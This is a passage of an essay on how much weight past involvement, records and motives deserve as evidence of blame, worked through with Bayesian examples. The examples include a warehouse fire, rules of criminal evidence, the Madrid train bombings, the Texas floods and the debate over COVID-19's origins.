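Presence works the same way for anything a person has to be there to do. If the owner sleeps in his office 300 nights a year, his presence on the night of the fire has a ratio of at most about 1.2. If that was his only night there all year, the ratio could be as high as 365. Lucia de Berk's presence at so many deaths seemed damning partly because people underestimated how often an innocent nurse would be on duty when patients died. The Wuhan laboratory that studied coronaviruses before the COVID-19 pandemic is another example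 of presence combined with ability. Neither presence nor ability is strong evidence of negligence, since a landlord can neglect his wiring from another country.

A similar past act, such as an earlier arson, is evidence of what someone is willing to do, while a record of carelessness is evidence that they might cause harm through negligence. For example, the 10% prior might consist of a 9% chance that the owner's negligence caused the fire and a 1% chance that he set it deliberately.

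| Explanation of the fire | Credence before the fine | Probability of such a fine | Credence after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's negligence | 9% | Certain | 83% |
| Arson by the owner | 1% | 1 in 50 | 0.2% |
| Neither | 90% | 1 in 50 | 17% |

The wiring fine makes arson less likely because negligence now explains the fire much better. An owner who saves money on wiring may be short of cash, which is a motive for burning down an insured building. But even if arsonists were five times as likely as innocent owners to have such a fine, credence in arson would still fall slightly, to 0.9%. Neighbours who hear about the wiring and decide that the owner burned the place for the insurance are treating good evidence of negligence as evidence of arson.

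Courts face the same problem. Hamer (2024), in *Relevance, Probative Value, and Admissibility in the Criminal Trial*, imagines a woman who says a man forced her to take part in unusual sexual acts. Other women say they did the same things with the defendant willingly. Their evidence helps identify him if he denies being the man, but if he admits the acts and says she consented, it no longer helps the prosecution and may help him.

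### Why courts restrict evidence of past misconduct

Guglielmo compared Rule 404(b) of the American Federal Rules of Evidence (govinfo, 2023) with judgements about the speeding driver. The rule bars using past misconduct to argue from a person's character, but may allow it for other purposes, such as proving opportunity or ruling out an accident. If the families sued the warehouse owner, their lawyer could use the fine to show that he knew about the wiring, but not to argue that he is careless and so was probably careless this time.

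Under Rule 403, a judge may also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Imwinkelried warns in *Admitting Evidence of an Accused’s Uncharged Misconduct* that jurors may convict someone for being a bad person even if they doubt that he committed this crime, and that they may overestimate how well character predicts what a person did on one occasion.

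The restriction is looser than it sounds. Capra and Richter (2018) point out in *Character Assassination* that American courts admit evidence of other misconduct under Rule 404(b) every day. The rule also doesn't mean that such evidence is worthless. The drafters' notes suggest that character evidence would be most useful in negligence cases, such as the families' case against the owner.

Some evidence suggests that people do not give earlier involvement too much weight. Redmayne (2002), in *The Relevance of Bad Character*, cites experiments by Sally Lloyd-Bostock on the effects of revealing a previous conviction. Magistrates' estimates of the probability of guilt rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and mock jurors' from 0.5 to 0.66. Those changes correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.3 and 1.9. Redmayne's statistics on reoffending suggest that the correct ratio can be much higher.

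An outsider who is only deciding what to believe has no jury to protect, and so no reason to ignore the fine. But the outsider still needs to avoid the jurors' mistakes, such as letting dislike of the owner make his negligence seem more likely than his record justifies.

Fairness is another reason for restricting the evidence. The legal scholar Levanon describes a reformed offender who was likely to reoffend, resisted, and was then wrongly convicted because people like her usually reoffend. Levanon thinks such a mistake is tragic and may be particularly unfair to the defendant. This unfairness is a good reason to require more evidence before punishing a defendant, but it does not change the probability that she is guilty.

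### Three gunshots and several fires

The American jurist John Henry Wigmore imagined a man out hunting who hears a bullet from his companion's gun whistle past his head. He may attribute it to bad aim. If a second bullet also narrowly misses him and a third hits him, he will conclude that his companion is probably shooting at him on purpose. Wigmore called this reasoning the doctrine of chances.

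According to Imwinkelried, the doctrine of chances requires that the incidents be similar and that the person have been involved in more of them than an innocent person normally would be. In *United States v. Woods*, a murder case, prosecutors showed that over 25 years, nine children in the defendant's care had suffered at least twenty episodes of cyanosis, in which a lack of oxygen turns the skin blue. Courts have also used the doctrine against owners who had several properties catch fire in a short time. But in 2020 a California court refused to apply it to a man who had fatally stabbed his wife and whose previous wife had died in a suspicious traffic accident, because the deaths were too different.

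Suppose three of an owner's five warehouses burn down over four years, and each had a 2% chance of burning down by accident in that time. If accidental fires are independent, the chance of at least three is about 1 in 13,000. This differs from the probability that the owner is innocent, which also depends on what fraction of owners burn down three of their own warehouses. If one in 20,000 does, the odds that this owner did are about 13,000 to 20,000, a probability of 39%.

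The fires may not be independent either. If the same incompetent electrician wired all five buildings, three accidental fires would be much less surprising. The calculation in de Berk's trial had a similar flaw. Even when chance is a poor explanation, we can't tell from the number of fires alone whether the owner was careless or malicious.

Imwinkelried thinks the doctrine avoids the forbidden argument from character because it relies on the improbability of repeated accidents. Rothstein, in *Comment*, discusses Sean Sullivan's attempt to defend the same view. But the doctrine is less clearly different from an argument from character than it sounds. After three shots, we suspect the man with the gun because an intention to kill could persist from one shot to the next, whereas a stumble usually would not, and a persistent intention is at least close to a disposition.

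Lawyers can easily slip from arguing that a person's past makes an accident less likely to arguing that it shows his character. In *State v. Skillicorn* (2021), a man said his truck had malfunctioned when he hit two cars. The prosecution used an earlier incident of reckless driving to suggest that the crash was no accident, then told the jury that he acts out when he is angry, "just like he did prior". Oregon's Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

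### Previous convictions and the usual suspects

Most past offenders do not commit the same crime again soon, which can make a previous conviction look like weak evidence. In a lecture published in Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, Hamer describes a review of studies of child sex offenders. About half the studies put the reoffending rate at around 15% over four to ten years. Some commentators have inferred that an earlier offence is better evidence of innocence than of guilt.

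Hamer argues that a past conviction is evidence if past offenders are more likely than other people to commit the crime. He compares a conviction with a motive. Most people with a motive for murder never kill anybody, but a motive is still evidence because people without one are even less likely to kill.

Redmayne calls this comparison "comparative propensity" and estimates it from English figures. Former prisoners with a previous conviction of any kind were 46 times as likely as the general population to commit a burglary within two years of release. The figure was 14 for violence and 10 for drug offences. By Bayes' theorem, burglars are also 46 times as likely as the general population to have such a record.

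But police often look first at people they already know, so an innocent suspect is more likely to have a record than a random member of the public. Suppose 80% of burglars have a record, compared with 2% of other people. If a witness happens to recognise a suspect in the street, his record has a likelihood ratio of 40. If the police found him by searching their files of past offenders, he was certain to have a record whether or not he was guilty, so the ratio is 1.

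Redmayne considers this objection and gives some reasons to think the problem is limited. Victims of violence often know who attacked them, so the police do not have to choose a suspect. In 2000, DNA from a crime scene had a 40% chance of matching a sample already on the British database. The database was fairly new, so this suggests the police were not overlooking most of the people who commit such crimes.

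Fenton and Neil (2000), in *The “Jury Observation Fallacy” and the use of Bayesian Networks*, show that the way police select suspects can even make a previous conviction evidence of innocence. They imagine a serious crime in a town of 10,000 people. A newspaper reader knows only that a jury has acquitted the defendant, and their model puts the probability of his guilt at 7.4%. The reader then learns that he has a conviction for a similar crime. In the model, this lowers the probability to 5.0%, although most people would expect it to rise. His record may explain why the police charged him without much evidence.

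The result depends on their assumptions. If the reader already had good reason to think the defendant guilty, the previous conviction would make his guilt more likely. Redmayne also objects that the model does not apply to jurors, and that the police can't realistically bring a case based only on a previous conviction.

*Incorporating implicit knowledge into the Bayesian model of prior conviction evidence* (Robinson, 2020) criticizes both Redmayne's model and the objection about police selection for ignoring the evidence that made the person a suspect in the first place. With the warehouse, we should also start by asking what made the owner a suspect. If the investigator went straight to the owner because of the fine, her suspicion already partly takes the fine into account. If she began with the fuse box and learned about the fine later, the fine is new evidence.

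English law has become more willing to let juries hear about past offences. In *Recognising propensity*, Redmayne (2011) explains that the Criminal Justice Act 2003 allows evidence of a defendant's propensity to commit crimes, but warns that some misunderstandings of it could make convictions unsafe. Judges ask whether the past convictions establish a propensity, whether that propensity makes the charge more likely to be true, and whether using those convictions would be unjust or unfair. An outsider judging the warehouse owner could usefully ask the second question.

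### Searching for a connection and counting it twice

After a disaster, people look for anyone with a suspicious connection to it, and they usually find someone. Suppose 20 people had something to do with the warehouse, including the owner, the tenants and several electricians. There is a 10% chance that one of them was at fault, and each is equally likely to be that person, so each has a 0.5% chance of being at fault before we check their safety records. Whoever was at fault would certainly have a bad record, but so would 5% of innocent people.

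The neighbours check all 20 electricians and find that only one has such a record. The record has a likelihood ratio of 20, which would have raised a suspect who started at 10% to 69%. But this electrician started at 0.5%, so the probability that he was at fault is now 10%. The neighbours know whom to suspect if somebody was to blame, but the probability that the fire was nobody's fault is still 90%.

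People can also search through many kinds of connection. Suppose the neighbours would have treated any of eight things as suspicious, such as a lawsuit, a debt or an angry letter. If an innocent owner has an independent 10% chance of each, he has a 57% chance of at least one. Finding at least one is therefore at most about 1.8 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The neighbours could guard against this problem by deciding what would count before they look, and by asking how many similar people would fail the same test.

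An outsider can also count a record twice if it prompted the accusation, as with the flickering lights. In the original story the neighbours blamed the owner before they heard about the fine, so the accusation and the fine could be separate pieces of evidence. But if the neighbours would have accused any owner with a fine and no owner without one, their accusation adds no evidence once an outsider knows about the fine.

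The same duplication can occur in an investigation. Inspectors search the owner's other buildings because of the fine, and they find a blocked exit and an old extinguisher. Nobody searches the buildings of owners without fines, so his record looks much worse than theirs, although theirs might have looked just as bad after an equally thorough search.

### The Madrid train bombings

On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, and it had good reasons at first. ETA had killed more than 800 people since the 1960s. The previous Christmas Eve, police had stopped ETA from bombing a train bound for Madrid, and less than two weeks before the attack they had intercepted a van carrying about half a tonne of explosives towards the city. The Basque president, Juan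 José Ibarretxe, who was no ally of the government, also blamed ETA that morning.

The government also had a motive to blame ETA. It had supported the invasion of Iraq, which most Spaniards opposed, and voters might see an attack by jihadists as a result of that decision. But ETA's record was the best evidence available that morning, and anyone who dismissed the accusation because it suited the government would have ignored that evidence.

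ETA's record did not fit the Madrid attack perfectly. ETA had telephoned warnings before its deadliest bombing, which killed 21 people at a Barcelona supermarket in 1987. Nobody gave a warning in Madrid, and the bombers seemed to want to kill as many people as possible. Jihadists also had a relevant record, having attacked a Spanish restaurant in Casablanca in 2003, and Osama bin Laden had named Spain as a target that October. Although ETA was the obvious suspect among groups that bombed Spain, it was a less obvious one among groups that set off several bombs at once to kill large numbers of civilians.

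By that evening, the police had found a van containing detonators and a recording of verses from the Quran near a station the bombers had used. An unexploded bomb then turned out to contain a different explosive from the one ETA usually used. Suppose ETA's record justified 80% credence in its guilt that morning, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the van's contents were a tenth as likely if ETA was guilty as if it was not, and the explosive a fifth as likely. The odds should then have fallen sharply.

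4 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 0.08, which is a credence of about 7%.

The figures are only illustrative, but they show how strong evidence about the event can outweigh a long record. The 80% already reflected ETA's past attacks, so mentioning them again could not make the accusation more likely. The United Nations Security Council named ETA in a resolution on the day of the attack, but that added no support because the Council had relied on the Spanish government's word.

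The government continued to treat ETA as the main suspect and lost the election. In 2007 a Spanish court convicted members of a jihadist cell and a former miner who had supplied explosives, and found no evidence that ETA was involved. The government was reasonable to suspect ETA at first, but it was too slow to lower its confidence.

### Cloud seeding and the Texas floods

In July 2025, floods in Kerr County, Texas, killed more than 130 people. According to Grist (2025), within hours commentators were arguing about who was responsible. Some people blamed cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles into clouds to encourage rain. Two days before the flood, the company Rainmaker had released about 70 grams of silver iodide into two clouds more than 100 miles away.

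The company had tried to make it rain in Texas just before a deadly flood. This is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because Texans have seeded clouds for decades to relieve drought. Many summer floods in the state would have some seeding operation within a few days and a couple of hundred miles. If half of comparable floods did, finding one before this flood would at most double the odds that seeding caused it.

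Rainmaker lacked the ability to cause the flood. Seeding can bring down only water that a cloud already holds, and estimates of the extra rain or snow it produces range from nothing to about 20%. Rainmaker said that the two clouds it had seeded disappeared within about two hours, and the storm that caused the flood drew on an enormous supply of tropical moisture. If someone gave the cloud-seeding explanation a prior of 1 in 100,000 for these reasons, a ratio of 2 would raise it to about 1 in 50,000, and even a ratio of 50 would raise it only to about 1 in 2,000.

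A more plausible accusation concerned the Trump administration's staffing cuts at the National Weather Service. The cuts were real, and understaffed forecasters are more likely to issue late warnings. But Grist reports that a *Wired* investigation found that the service had done its job and that communication had broken down elsewhere. Once we have good evidence about the warnings themselves, the staffing cuts should have little further effect on our credence in the accusation.

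Other involvement is relevant to the deaths but not to the rain. Kerr County had decided not to install outdoor sirens, and some cabins at Camp Mystic, where 27 children and counsellors died, stood in what Grist calls "extremely hazardous" floodplains. These facts support a claim that people failed to prepare for a flood. Showing that a particular official was at fault would take further evidence about what that person knew and could have done.

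### Why involvement attracts blame

The blogger Jai Dhyani proposed in 2015 that many people follow a "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics", which says that anyone who observes or interacts with a problem can be blamed for it. The name jokingly refers to an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which observing a particle changes it. One of Dhyani's examples is a New York City programme that helped families at risk of homelessness but could not help everyone. The city began tracking some of the families it had turned away to find out whether the help worked, and critics accused it of experimenting on them. People who had ignored those families altogether drew no such criticism.

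Dhyani was writing about moral blame for not doing enough, so his examples do not show that people mistake contact for causation. An experiment gives some support to the broader idea that involvement attracts blame. Mandel (2009), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, asked 80 students about a crash in which a drunk teenager speeds into a junction and hits a car that has just moved off after waiting at the lights, injuring its driver. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students' average blame ratings were 6.55 for the teenager and 3.38 for the injured driver. They rated the injured driver's choices 2.43 as a cause of the crash, so they blamed him more than they thought he had contributed.

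Some of this may come from the wording. The story mentioned that the injured driver had taken an unusual route and braked hard for a yellow light, and the questionnaire called his driving "indecisive". Students who were unsure may also have chosen numbers near the middle of the scale, though Mandel points out that this would not explain why they rated blame higher than causation. The more the students thought the teenager had caused the crash, the less they blamed the injured driver.

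If people tend to blame whoever was involved, they will accuse many involved parties who did nothing wrong. The accusation therefore deserves less weight, but the involvement itself still counts. For example, if a company inspects a dangerous warehouse and warns the owner, newspapers may name it after a fire, but they won't name a company that refused the job. An outsider should ask whether the inspection made a fire more likely or only made the company easier to identify.

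### Involvement that people cannot see

Powerful people and organisations can often avoid visible contact with a harm they help to cause. In 2016, American regulators fined Wells Fargo after its employees had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people, mostly junior staff. Senior managers had set sales targets that many employees could not meet honestly. They had not opened the accounts themselves, so anyone who looked only for people who had handled the accounts would have missed them.

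A clean record is weaker evidence of innocence for some parties than for others. Suppose a search of public records would find an earlier fine for 60% of small landlords whose wrongdoing caused a fire, and for 2% of innocent ones. If the search finds nothing, credence in a small landlord's guilt should fall from 10% to about 4%. Now suppose a large company owns its warehouses through a chain of subsidiaries, so the same search would find a fine for only 5% of guilty companies and 2% of innocent ones. Finding nothing should lower credence in the company's guilt only from 10% to 9.7%.

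When a small landlord has a fine and a large company seems to have none, the reason may be that outsiders can search his records more easily. The company's clean record still isn't evidence of guilt, since most innocent companies have one too. But if the company decided how much the landlord could spend on repairs, the budget it set might be better evidence of what caused the fire than his fine is.

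## The origin of COVID-19 as a test case

The COVID-19 pandemic gave people worldwide a reason to look for a culprit. Doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan reported the first cases in December 2019. Countries have since reported more than 7 million deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO), which estimates that at least 20 million people died. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied coronaviruses related to the one that causes COVID-19. The institute, the Chinese government and the American agencies that had helped fund its research all had reasons to deny that the institute was at fault.

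### Accident, negligence and deliberate release

WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), written by a group of independent scientists who advise the organization, compares four explanations. The virus may have spread to people from animals. A researcher may have caught it while collecting samples or through a breach of laboratory safety. It may have come from abroad on frozen goods. Or scientists may have engineered it, and it then escaped through a similar breach.

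None of these involves a deliberate release, since even in the fourth the scientists lose the virus by accident. American intelligence agencies agree that nobody developed it as a weapon. Yet according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), Senator Rand Paul and the Trump administration say that the virus leaked "either accidentally or intentionally". The laboratory's presence in Wuhan is some evidence for an accident, but very weak evidence that anybody chose to start an epidemic in their own city.

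A laboratory accident need not involve negligence, since a careful researcher could catch a virus from a bat. But if staff handled dangerous viruses without proper protection, they were negligent whether or not a virus escaped.

Somebody may also have been negligent if the virus came from animals. After an earlier coronavirus, SARS, spread from wildlife to people in 2002, China promised to clean up its markets. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, officials fined a vendor of raccoon dogs at a Wuhan market several times, but the stall stayed open. That vendor is much like the warehouse owner with the faulty wiring, so people who want a culprit can find one in either explanation.

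### The case for a laboratory accident

The bat viruses most similar to the COVID-19 virus come from southern China and Laos, about 1,500 kilometres from Wuhan. Wuhan has Asia's largest coronavirus laboratory. Peter Miller, who has argued publicly for an animal origin, estimated from population figures that about 1.5% of natural pandemics of this kind would begin in Wuhan. He thought the figure might be 5% to 10% because the city is a centre of trade.

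Suppose that one in 50 new coronavirus pandemics comes from a laboratory, and that all of those begin in Wuhan. On Miller's lowest figure, the location has a likelihood ratio of about 67 in favor of a laboratory origin.

1/49 × 67 = 1.37, which is a credence of about 58% in a laboratory origin.

His highest figure gives a ratio of 10 and a credence of 17%. The location is therefore substantial evidence, but its strength depends on how often such pandemics would start in Wuhan anyway.

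The institute's research plans connect it more specifically to the virus. The virus has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human airway cells, and no other known virus in its immediate family has one. In 2018 the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance, the Wuhan institute and other partners applied for a grant to collect bat coronaviruses and add such sites to them. The funder turned down the proposal, known as DEFUSE, but scientists sometimes use other money to do work that a funder has rejected. The institute also did some coronavirus research at only a medium level of biosafety.

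Nobody has found an infected animal from the Wuhan markets. China has also refused to give the WHO laboratory staff's health records or any safety audits, so if there was an accident, the best evidence of it may be in files that outsiders can't see.

### The case for an animal origin

Many of the first known patients were connected to the Huanan Seafood Market, which sold live wild animals. According to Miller, the first five confirmed patients were vendors there. About half of the first 40 had links to the market, and many early patients without a link lived near it. Researchers later found traces of the virus in the same stalls as DNA from animals that can catch it. The Catalan newspaper Ara reported on a 2025 study arguing that wildlife traders carried both SARS and the COVID-19 virus hundreds of miles to city markets. If so, the distance from Wuhan to the bats is less surprising.

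The virus doesn't seem to have been spreading for long before these cases. WHO advisers cite tests on 43,850 samples that Wuhan blood banks had stored before December 2019, with no reported positives. Cases also doubled about every three and a half days, so if the epidemic had started a month earlier, there should have been roughly 250 times as many cases.

People who favour the laboratory explanation reply that doctors found cases around the market because they were looking there. This probably explains some of the pattern, but not most of it. Doctors began using contact with the market as a criterion for diagnosis only on 3 January 2020, and 10 of the 19 earliest patients at one group of hospitals already had links to it. The two sides also disagree about a Mr Chen, who had no link to the market. According to his records, he fell ill on 8 December, before the first vendor did. Miller says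 Chen was in hospital for dental trouble that day and caught the virus there later.

The animal DNA is weaker evidence than it seems. The biologist Jesse Bloom found that the virus turned up most often alongside DNA from a fish that can't catch it. Infected people had probably contaminated the stalls, so the swabs can't show which animal, if any, was infected.

It is also unclear whether the Wuhan institute could have made the virus. Under the DEFUSE proposal, a laboratory in North Carolina would have done most of the engineering, although an early draft suggested that the Wuhan team might do some of the tests. The institute's published lists contain no virus similar enough to have been the starting point, but it could have had unpublished samples. The WHO's advisers think the furin site could have evolved naturally, as similar sites have in other coronaviruses. They found no evidence that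 favoured engineering, but say the biological data do not refute it.

### The Rootclaim debate

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' theorem to disputed questions. Rootclaim concluded that the virus came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of the project's conclusions. Miller, a programmer and physics student, accepted, staking a large part of his savings.

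Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who warned against easy charges of bias, describes the debate in *Practically-A-Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten. He also held the stakes. The debaters chose two judges: Will van Treuren, who has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, a mathematician with experience in virology. The judges watched three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics and how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides spoke for an hour and a half and then spent three hours on questions. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, took Wilf's place for the genetics session.

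Both judges decided for Miller. Van Treuren calculated odds of about 280 to 1 in favour of an animal origin and Stansifer about 1,300 to 1, but both used these figures only to supplement their reasoning. Stansifer doubted that such a calculation was an appropriate way to settle the question. At about the same time, a group of forecasters with strong records put the probability of an animal origin at 75%. Alexander raised his estimate of that probability from about 50% to 90%.

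The debate was less successful as a demonstration of Bayesian reasoning. Alexander compared six people's calculations, including both debaters', and found that the odds spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Miller's figures account for most of that range, and Astral Codex Ten later explained that he had made up the most extreme ones to tease Rootclaim. Without the debaters' figures, the odds still differed by a factor of 50.

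### Where the estimates diverged

The table separates the laboratory's involvement from the evidence about the market. It follows Miller's later breakdown of everyone's figures, which required some guesswork about Stansifer's.

| | Odds for a new coronavirus pandemic in Wuhan, before the market and genetic evidence | Likelihood ratio of the first known cases being at the market, in favour of animals |
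|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 16 to 1 for the laboratory | 1.5 |
| Van Treuren | 12 to 1 for animals | 1,000 |
| Stansifer | 2.6 to 1 for animals | 2,000 |
| Miller | About 570,000 to 1 for animals | 4,000 |

The first column depends on how often laboratories leak and on what the institute was doing. Wilf thought there was a 50% chance that the institute secretly had a virus close enough to be the starting point. Van Treuren put this at 1% and Miller at 0.1%. Stansifer also used 50%, but later said the true figure was lower. They disagree about the weight of earlier involvement, and the institute's records might settle this.

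The second column has little to do with the laboratory's research. Miller argued that about one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked at the market, so a leaked virus had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing there. Wilf eventually put the chance at 10%, noting that the market was crowded and badly ventilated, that the same vendors came every day, and that a later outbreak in Beijing also began at a seafood market. Miller answered that infected frozen fish had started the Beijing outbreak, and that the virus had spread through the Wuhan market no faster than anywhere else.

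The market mattered more to the verdict than the odds in the first column. If van Treuren and Stansifer had used Wilf's ratio for the market and kept all their other figures, van Treuren would have given a laboratory origin a probability of about 70%, and Stansifer 50%. If they had instead changed only the first column to Wilf's odds, the probabilities would have been about 40% and 3%. Wilf agrees that the market is the crux, and says that the rest of the evidence favours a leak.

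The two sides disagreed less about the genetics than they seemed to. Wilf thought the insertion that created the furin site was about 30 times as probable if the virus came from a laboratory, and Miller put the figure at 50 during the debate. But Miller argued that no engineer would choose some of the site's other details.

Wilf (2024) complains in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* that he kept his figures moderate to allow for mistakes, while Miller did not, so the judges gave Miller's evidence too much weight. He is right that estimates should allow for mistakes. A DNA match may have a one in a billion chance of being a coincidence, but the chance that a laboratory mixed up the samples is much greater. Likewise, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 should allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Alexander cut his ratio for the market from 10,000 to 500, partly for this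 reason. But the verdict does not depend on extreme figures. With a ratio of only 50, van Treuren's calculation would still give a 93% probability of an animal origin, and Stansifer's would give 97%.

### Whether people wanted a laboratory to be at fault

Astral Codex Ten cites polling in which 66% of Americans believed the virus came from a laboratory and 16% believed in a natural origin. If people prefer explanations that name a culprit, this majority is weak evidence for a laboratory origin. Their beliefs also weren't independent, because most of these people knew much the same few facts about Wuhan.

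But the wish for a culprit may not be the main reason a majority favours a leak. People who hear that a coronavirus epidemic began near a coronavirus laboratory can suspect the laboratory without wanting someone to blame. One of Alexander's readers suggested that others came to favour a leak because virologists' poor arguments against it had annoyed them.

The laboratory was in Wuhan and the DEFUSE proposal was written whether or not people wanted a culprit. But that wish could have led people to collect doubtful evidence. Miller spent much of the debate answering claims about earlier patients, such as a British man who told a newspaper that he had caught the virus in November 2019 and that his cat had died of it. An outsider should ask how many such claims people had checked and dropped before treating the remaining ones as evidence.

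### Whether scientists and governments wanted a natural origin

Virologists also had a motive to reject a laboratory origin, because an accident on this scale could have ended some of their research. According to Alexander, leaked messages show that in early 2020 several leading virologists privately thought a laboratory origin was about as likely as not, while trying to steer other people away from the idea. If he is right, their public statements from that time deserve much less weight than outsiders gave them.

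But the virologists did not decide where the first patients worked or lived. Anyone can check the later analyses of those cases, and critics have found mistakes in them. Researchers in one study first put the odds at 99 to 1 that the virus had spread from animals to people twice, then reduced them to 6 to 1 after somebody found an error in their code. The judges and forecasters, who had no virology research of their own to protect, also favoured an animal origin. Their opinions are a better guide than those of virologists whose work was under suspicion.

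The Chinese government had reasons to hide evidence of either a market origin or a laboratory leak. Police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about patients from the market. Officials denied that the market had sold raccoon dogs, and the authorities killed the animals there without testing any raccoon dogs. In 2025 the government said that frozen goods had brought the virus from abroad. Such a government would probably keep the laboratory's records secret whether or not there had been a leak. If it would do so 95% of the time after a leak and 80% of the time otherwise, its secrecy favors a leak by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

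More importantly, the secrecy kept investigators from searching the institute freely, so the lack of proof against it is only weak evidence of its innocence. After the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, a map of the victims pointed to a military laboratory that the authorities were protecting, whereas the map of cases in Wuhan points to the market. Chinese officials supplied the records behind the Wuhan map and may have left some out, but they had little reason to invent a pattern that made their markets look dangerous.

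### The early dismissal of the laboratory explanation

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. One signatory headed EcoHealth Alliance, and the journal later published a fuller statement of his interests. *Evidence and Echoes*, a teaching case from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes how reasonable debate among scientists soon gave way to a single dominant account, and how people who proposed a laboratory origin faced heavy criticism.

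The signatories relied on genetic studies, so they were not simply arguing that people want someone to blame. But calling an idea a conspiracy theory invites others to explain why people believe it instead of asking whether it is true, a habit C. S. Lewis called Bulverism. The label was also inaccurate. A laboratory accident involves no conspiracy, although covering one up would. Treating every laboratory explanation alike made an ordinary accident seem as far-fetched as some people's claim that China had built a biological weapon.

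Anyone who rejected an accident because people wanted a culprit misused the argument from motive, which could at most justify ignoring the idea's popularity. In early 2020 the outbreak's location was one of the few facts available, and scientists had not yet published the detailed studies of the market. The evidence at that time could justify a credence of 20% or 30% in an accident, but not a confident denial.

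That remains true even if the virus came from animals, because later evidence cannot justify confidence people had before they saw it. Proof that some virologists misled the public also would not make a leak more likely, unless they knew of one and were hiding it. In early 2020 they seem to have been as uncertain as everyone else.

### Official assessments up to late 2026

The WHO's advisers concluded in June 2025 that the available scientific evidence best supported an animal origin, but said they could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident without the information China had withheld. In the news release WHO (2025), the director-general said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table", which is compatible with thinking one of them much more likely. In *COVID’s origins*, a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, 23 of the group's 27 original members repeated that most peer-reviewed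 evidence supports an animal origin.

American intelligence agencies disagree with one another. These are their most recent published positions, with the confidence they have stated.

| Agency | Origin it thinks more likely | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Animals | Low |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
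| Central Intelligence Agency (since January 2025) | Laboratory | Low |

Low confidence is a judgment that an agency's information is thin or unreliable, not a probability. The agencies share much of their information, so it would be a mistake to count their conclusions as independent votes. In 2023 they reported having no direct evidence that any Wuhan laboratory had the virus before the pandemic. German newspapers reported in 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had in 2020 put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95%, but the service has not published its evidence.

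The Trump administration is much more certain. In 2025 it replaced some government pages about COVID-19 with The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025). In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents that she said showed that Anthony Fauci had influenced the agencies' assessments. Fauci had led the American institute that funded some of the Wuhan research. ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID (Press Release)* (2026) accuses him of promoting an animal origin to hide his part in the research, and of lying to Congress when he denied discussing viral research with intelligence officials.

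If the accusation is true, outsiders should give less weight to the agencies that favoured an animal origin. It would not affect the evidence from the market, which does not depend on Fauci. The administration also has a motive, since it has blamed both China and Fauci for years. Even so, the press release calls the leak "unintentional". It accuses Fauci of funding dangerous research and concealing it, which he could have done even if the virus came from animals.

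In August 2026, Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's pandemic response, said he had once thought the virus almost surely natural but now thought a laboratory leak more likely. Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, quotes him as citing "information I learned". Jha had no obvious wish to reach this conclusion, so his change of mind is better evidence than another statement from someone who has always blamed the laboratory. But outsiders can't examine what he learned. If a leak would make such a change of mind twice as likely, someone who began with the forecasters' 25% for a laboratory origin should move to 40%. Anyone who has already taken the Central Intelligence Agency's assessment into account should move less, because Jha may have seen the same information.
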